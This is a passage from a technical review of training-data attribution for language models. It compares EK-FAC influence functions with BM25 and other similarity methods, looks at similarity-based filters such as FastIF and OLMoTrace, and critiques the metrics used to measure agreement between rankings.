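Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $\text{IDF}_w$ is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length and $\bar D$ is the average length. The fraction levels off as $n_w$ grows, so a tenth occurrence of "cat" adds much less than the first. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly it levels off, and $b$ controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. The model affects the score only through the words it wrote.

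EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, the gradient is a $P \times M$ matrix $G$, and the exact curvature matrix would have $(MP)^2$ entries. Grosse and colleagues avoid computing it in three steps:

1. Over a sample of training text, they measure how the layer's inputs vary together and how the error signals at its outputs vary together. This gives an $M \times M$ and a $P \times P$ matrix.
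2. They compute the eigenvectors of both, $Q_A$ and $Q_S$. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from either matrix, defines a direction in the layer's weights.
3. They measure the average squared gradient $\Lambda_{jk}$ along each of these $MP$ directions and use it as the curvature.

Inverting the curvature then only requires division. With $\tilde G = Q_S^\top G\, Q_A$, the layer contributes

$$\sum_{j,k} \frac{\tilde G_{jk}(z_{\text{test}})\,\tilde G_{jk}(z)}{\Lambda_{jk}+\lambda}$$

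to the influence score, where the damping $\lambda$ is a tenth of the layer's average $\Lambda_{jk}$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 3 million stored numbers instead of a trillion. The researchers fit the matrices once per model and reuse them for every query, whereas LiSSA has to start again each time. On small image and regression models and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA did, and better than Grad-Dot.

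### How many documents the rankings share

The table shows the results for OLMo2-1B, averaged over the 100 queries.

| Depth of the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found there by influence (%) | Influence's top 100 found there by BM25 (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 28 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 80 | 65 | 20 |

The two top-100 lists share only 11 documents, though that is 110 times what chance would give. Documents that share many words with the query usually have fairly high influence, but documents with high influence often share few words with it. Anders and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, shown in the two middle columns. They found it in all six models, although on Gemma3-1B it disappeared beyond rank 5,000.

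Part of the asymmetry may come from how influence was computed. The influence ranking used the absolute value of each score, so a document that would make the response less likely can rank first. The scores also weren't normalised, so a document with a large gradient can rank high for many unrelated queries. Neither property by itself raises a document's BM25 score.

Agreement also varied widely around these averages, from almost complete for some queries to none for others. The two rankings' top three documents matched closely for "Renewable energy sources include", but they had none in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". The first opening has distinctive words for BM25 to match, and the second has hardly any. For an opening about unlocking a door, the document BM25 ranked third was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and it ranked 9,772nd by influence.

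When Anders and colleagues replaced EK-FAC with Grad-Dot, the overlap with BM25 in the top 100 fell from 11% to about 1%. They conclude that better influence estimates agree more with similarity. Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the top results for their 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC's top sequences clearly shared tokens with the query, while Grad-Dot's had no noticeable connection to it. But any score with more varied top results than unnormalised Grad-Dot would overlap more with BM25. A test with Grad-Cos would have shown how much of the increase comes from curvature.

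Influence rankings may also agree less with BM25 as models grow. Grosse and colleagues used a query in which an AI assistant rejects a proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, warning of "a race to the bottom". The most influential sequence for the 810-million-parameter model used the same phrase in a discussion of parody, while for the 52-billion-parameter model it was a text about designing objectives for AI agents. In larger models, influence also carried over better between languages, which BM25 can't detect because it matches shared words. Anders and colleagues tested only models close in size to the 810-million-parameter one.

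### Similarity as a first filter

Scoring the 100,000 documents for one query on OLMo2-1B took about an hour on 16 V100 graphics processors. Anders and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries over a billion documents would take 20 days on 1,024 newer H200 processors. This seems far too low, because their own figures give about 2,000 days if the time grows in proportion to the numbers of queries and documents, as they assume. To reduce the computation, they propose retrieving candidates with BM25 and computing influence only for those.

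In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) computed influence only for the test case's nearest neighbours, measured by L2 distance between final-layer representations. They also sped up the inverse-Hessian estimate by running several noisy estimates in parallel and averaging them. For a BERT model trained on about 390,000 natural language inference pairs, the two changes together cut the time per test case from over two hours to about a minute and a half.

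A filter of this kind is only useful if it keeps the examples that the full computation would have ranked highest. Both papers measured this:

| Filter | Share of the data kept (%) | Most influential examples kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, OLMo2-1B | 1 | 28 |
| BM25, OLMo2-1B | 20 | 65 |
| Nearest neighbours, BERT | 1.3 | about 20 |
| Nearest neighbours, BERT | 13 | about 60 |

Both filters beat random selection by a wide margin, but they still discard most of the influential examples when they keep about 1% of the data. The 80-fold speedup that Guo and colleagues report requires keeping only 1,000 pairs, or about 0.3%, so filtering at that level must discard at least as many. When the model's prediction was wrong, their filter kept fewer of the harmful examples, which someone debugging a mistake is looking for, than of the helpful ones.

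Anders and colleagues report a more encouraging figure for whether the documents BM25 chooses tend to be influential. They took BM25's top 100 documents for each query, added 100 random documents, and scored them all by influence. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.83, which means that a document chosen by BM25 had a higher influence score than a random one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The opposite test, which scores influence's top 100 with BM25, measures how well BM25 would keep the influential documents. Its AUC was only 0.63, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that BM25 may miss a considerable portion of these documents.

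The figure of 0.63 probably understates how well BM25 performs. Anders and colleagues pooled the raw scores from all queries, and BM25 scores are higher for queries with many words. An influential document for a short query can therefore score below a random document for a long one, but a filter that handles one query at a time never compares the two. Joining the percentages in the first results table with straight lines gives a rough AUC of 0.75 for BM25 within a single query. Even so, a BM25 filter that keeps 1% of the documents would lose 72% of the 100 documents ranked highest by influence.

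Losing influential pairs to the filter may do less damage than it seems. Guo and colleagues removed up to 100 of the most helpful or harmful pairs for a test case and retrained the model. The loss changed about as much when they chose the pairs with the filter as when they searched the full training set. Perhaps the neighbours that passed the filter were as influential as the pairs it missed, or perhaps the full ranking was too inaccurate for its exact order to matter. The effects were small, though, so a difference would be hard to detect. The researchers also didn't test removing neighbours chosen by similarity alone, so the experiment can't show how much ranking them by influence added.

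Results from Grosse and colleagues also suggest that a filter can work well. They computed influence only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most heavily weighted tokens with a query. They estimate that, for most queries, they would have had to scan about 5 million sequences without the filter to find ten equally influential ones. The filter was thus roughly 500 times as efficient as random search at finding *some* highly influential text.

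They nevertheless warn that the filter "significantly biases the results". If two queries lead to different influential texts, the difference may come from the model or only from the words the filter matched. Text that shares a query's ideas but not its words never reaches the influence calculation. Influence is also spread across many sequences. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, so even a filter that kept exactly that 1% could miss most of the positive influence.

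### Filters in use

Anders and colleagues suggest adding an influence step to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI that traces the output of its OLMo models to their training data. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for the longest stretches of a response that occur there word for word, and keeps those with the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and sorts them with BM25. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response, without a graphics processor.

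A human expert rated the relevance of documents retrieved by an early version of Liu and colleagues' word-for-word search on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document scored 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't interpret the documents as having caused the response. Ranking the retrieved documents by influence could change their order, but it couldn't recover any that the search had missed. Anders and colleagues didn't test this kind of search, so their overlap figures don't show how many influential documents it would miss.

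Filtering by similarity does less harm when comparing the influence of two kinds of text, because the retrieved texts don't have to include the most influential text in the corpus as long as they represent each kind fairly. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked where models learn to state how confident they are in an answer. For each test question, they used BM25 to retrieve ten training texts about the question's content and ten that resembled a statement of confidence, and compared the gradient cosines of the two groups. The text about the content had the higher cosine in about 59% of pairs on OLMo2-7B, but in only 44% on OLMo2-13B. The larger model may therefore have learned to sound confident partly from texts unrelated to the question.

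### Agreement across twelve methods

Anders and colleagues left out embeddings, though they expect them to work better than BM25. Their results therefore concern shared words, and can't show how well representation similarity agrees with influence. Schoenegger and Roth compared a wider range of methods, in four families:

- **Gradients:** raw, scaled to length 1, adjusted for the Adam optimiser, or multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian.
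- **Internal states:** the last token's final hidden state (RepSim), the average over all tokens, or a summary of the attention patterns.
- **Embeddings:** vectors from two separate embedding models.
- **Shared words:** BM25, TF-IDF and the Jaccard index, which is the share of words that two texts have in common.

Researchers fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random training documents for each of the 35 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement in three ways. Suppose one method gives four training reviews A, B, C and D the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 for a test review, and another gives them 3, 4, 1 and 2.

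*Representational alignment* measures whether the two methods place the same training reviews close together, without involving the test review. If both methods place A near B and C near D, with the two pairs far apart, alignment is high.

*Functional alignment* is the correlation between the two rankings for the test review. Both methods rank A and B above C and D, but the order of A and B is reversed between the two rankings, as is the order of C and D, so the Spearman correlation is 0.6. Kendall's $\tau$ counts the pairs of reviews that the methods put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here it is $(4-2)/6$, or about 0.33.

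*Cross-method predictability* measures how well the difference between two documents' scores under one method predicts which of them the other method ranks higher. In the example, predicting that the second method ranks each pair in the same order as the first would be right for four of the six pairs, or 67%. Schoenegger and Roth draw 2,000 pairs for every test case, fit a logistic regression on 80% of them and measure its accuracy on the rest.

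Methods from the same family had similar representations, and their rankings correlated moderately. The correlation between gradients and embeddings was negligible, even lower than the modest values Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found on BERT. Accuracy in predicting pairs was consistently above 0.75 only for some combinations of methods from the same family. It fell to 0.56 between Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients on general instruction data. Across families, only embeddings and shared words predicted each other with accuracy above 0.65.

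The overlap that Anders and colleagues found between BM25 and influence doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because the two studies examined different parts of the ranking. In 100,000 random web pages, only a few concern the subject of a query, and both methods can put some of those near the top. The 1,000 documents in the other study came from a single fine-tuning dataset, where most texts have a similar form, and the correlations cover the whole ranking. Repeated wording also distorted BM25's rankings, which often matched texts on instructions or role descriptions that recur throughout a dataset, while gradients and internal states grouped refusals with other refusals even when the topics differed.

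### What predicting pairs can explain

Schoenegger and Roth argue that different families do equally well on practical tasks because they agree on pairs of documents, though not on full rankings. Their evidence is predictability, but this measure can't separate agreement on pairs from agreement on full rankings.

The logistic regression has one input, the difference between the first method's scores, and no constant term. All it can learn is whether a higher score from the first method goes with a higher or a lower rank from the second. Its accuracy for a test case is therefore close to

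$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is the Kendall correlation between the same two rankings. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5 or $-0.5$, and 0.65 to a $\tau$ of 0.3 or $-0.3$. The only new element is that the sign no longer counts.

Ignoring the sign can make opposite rankings look like agreement. If $\tau$ is 0.5 for one test case and $-0.5$ for another, the average correlation is zero, but the accuracy is 0.75 for both. Something similar must explain why the paper finds that ordinary gradient scores and Hessian-adjusted ones predict each other's ordering of pairs well despite a negligible average correlation. Someone substituting ordinary gradient scores for Hessian-adjusted ones would need to know which direction applies to each test case, and the regression learns this from the Hessian-adjusted scores for 1,600 pairs.

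The accuracies across families are also too low to explain much. They are below 0.65, so the methods disagree on more than a third of pairs even after the regression has picked the better direction. Schoenegger and Roth ran no practical tasks and left for future work whether predictability forecasts performance on them. A simpler explanation is that many different sets of examples can serve the same purpose. If hundreds of training texts teach a model to answer questions from a passage, two methods can select different ones and produce equally good models.

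Schoenegger and Roth advise that a low-compute first filter should come from the same family as the final method. For influence functions, that means a gradient-based filter, which would avoid approximating the Hessian but still require computing a gradient for every document.

### Agreement and accuracy

When the two rankings disagree, either may be the more accurate one. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), gradient similarity and influence functions agreed strongly on the worst examples in a dataset of preferences between summaries, but hardly more than chance on the best. In retraining tests, gradient similarity was better at identifying the best examples. Removing the 30% it ranked highest reduced the retrained model to chance accuracy, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest left accuracy at about 56%. Influence functions were more useful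 for pruning the worst examples. They raised accuracy by up to 1.5%, while gradient similarity did no better than random pruning, even though the two rankings agreed strongly on those examples.

Whether BM25 or influence works better depends on what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues tested both on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much higher each scored for the correct version than for the incorrect one, then checked whether the top ten contained the construction being tested. For reflexives like "himself", BM25 was right every time and the best influence method only 30% of the time. Influence did better than BM25 on sentences such as "There are few cars", where it reached 86%, and on facts, where it reached at most 35%.

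BM25 got a perfect result because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", and it searches for the differing word, which here defines a correct answer. Influence functions also returned related sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which the test counts as wrong. On facts, searching for the differing word hurt BM25's results. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it looks for "France" and gives no extra credit to sentences that also mention Paris.

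Yu and colleagues describe a case where the influence ranking is more clearly wrong. They taught Qwen3.5-4B the outputs of invented functions, so only the documents describing a function could have taught the model its output. With one document per function, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per function, only 45% of EK-FAC's top 50 were correct. The rest were about other functions and taught the model nothing about the one being tested, so the correct documents should have ranked above them, even though the influence was split among 50 documents. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.
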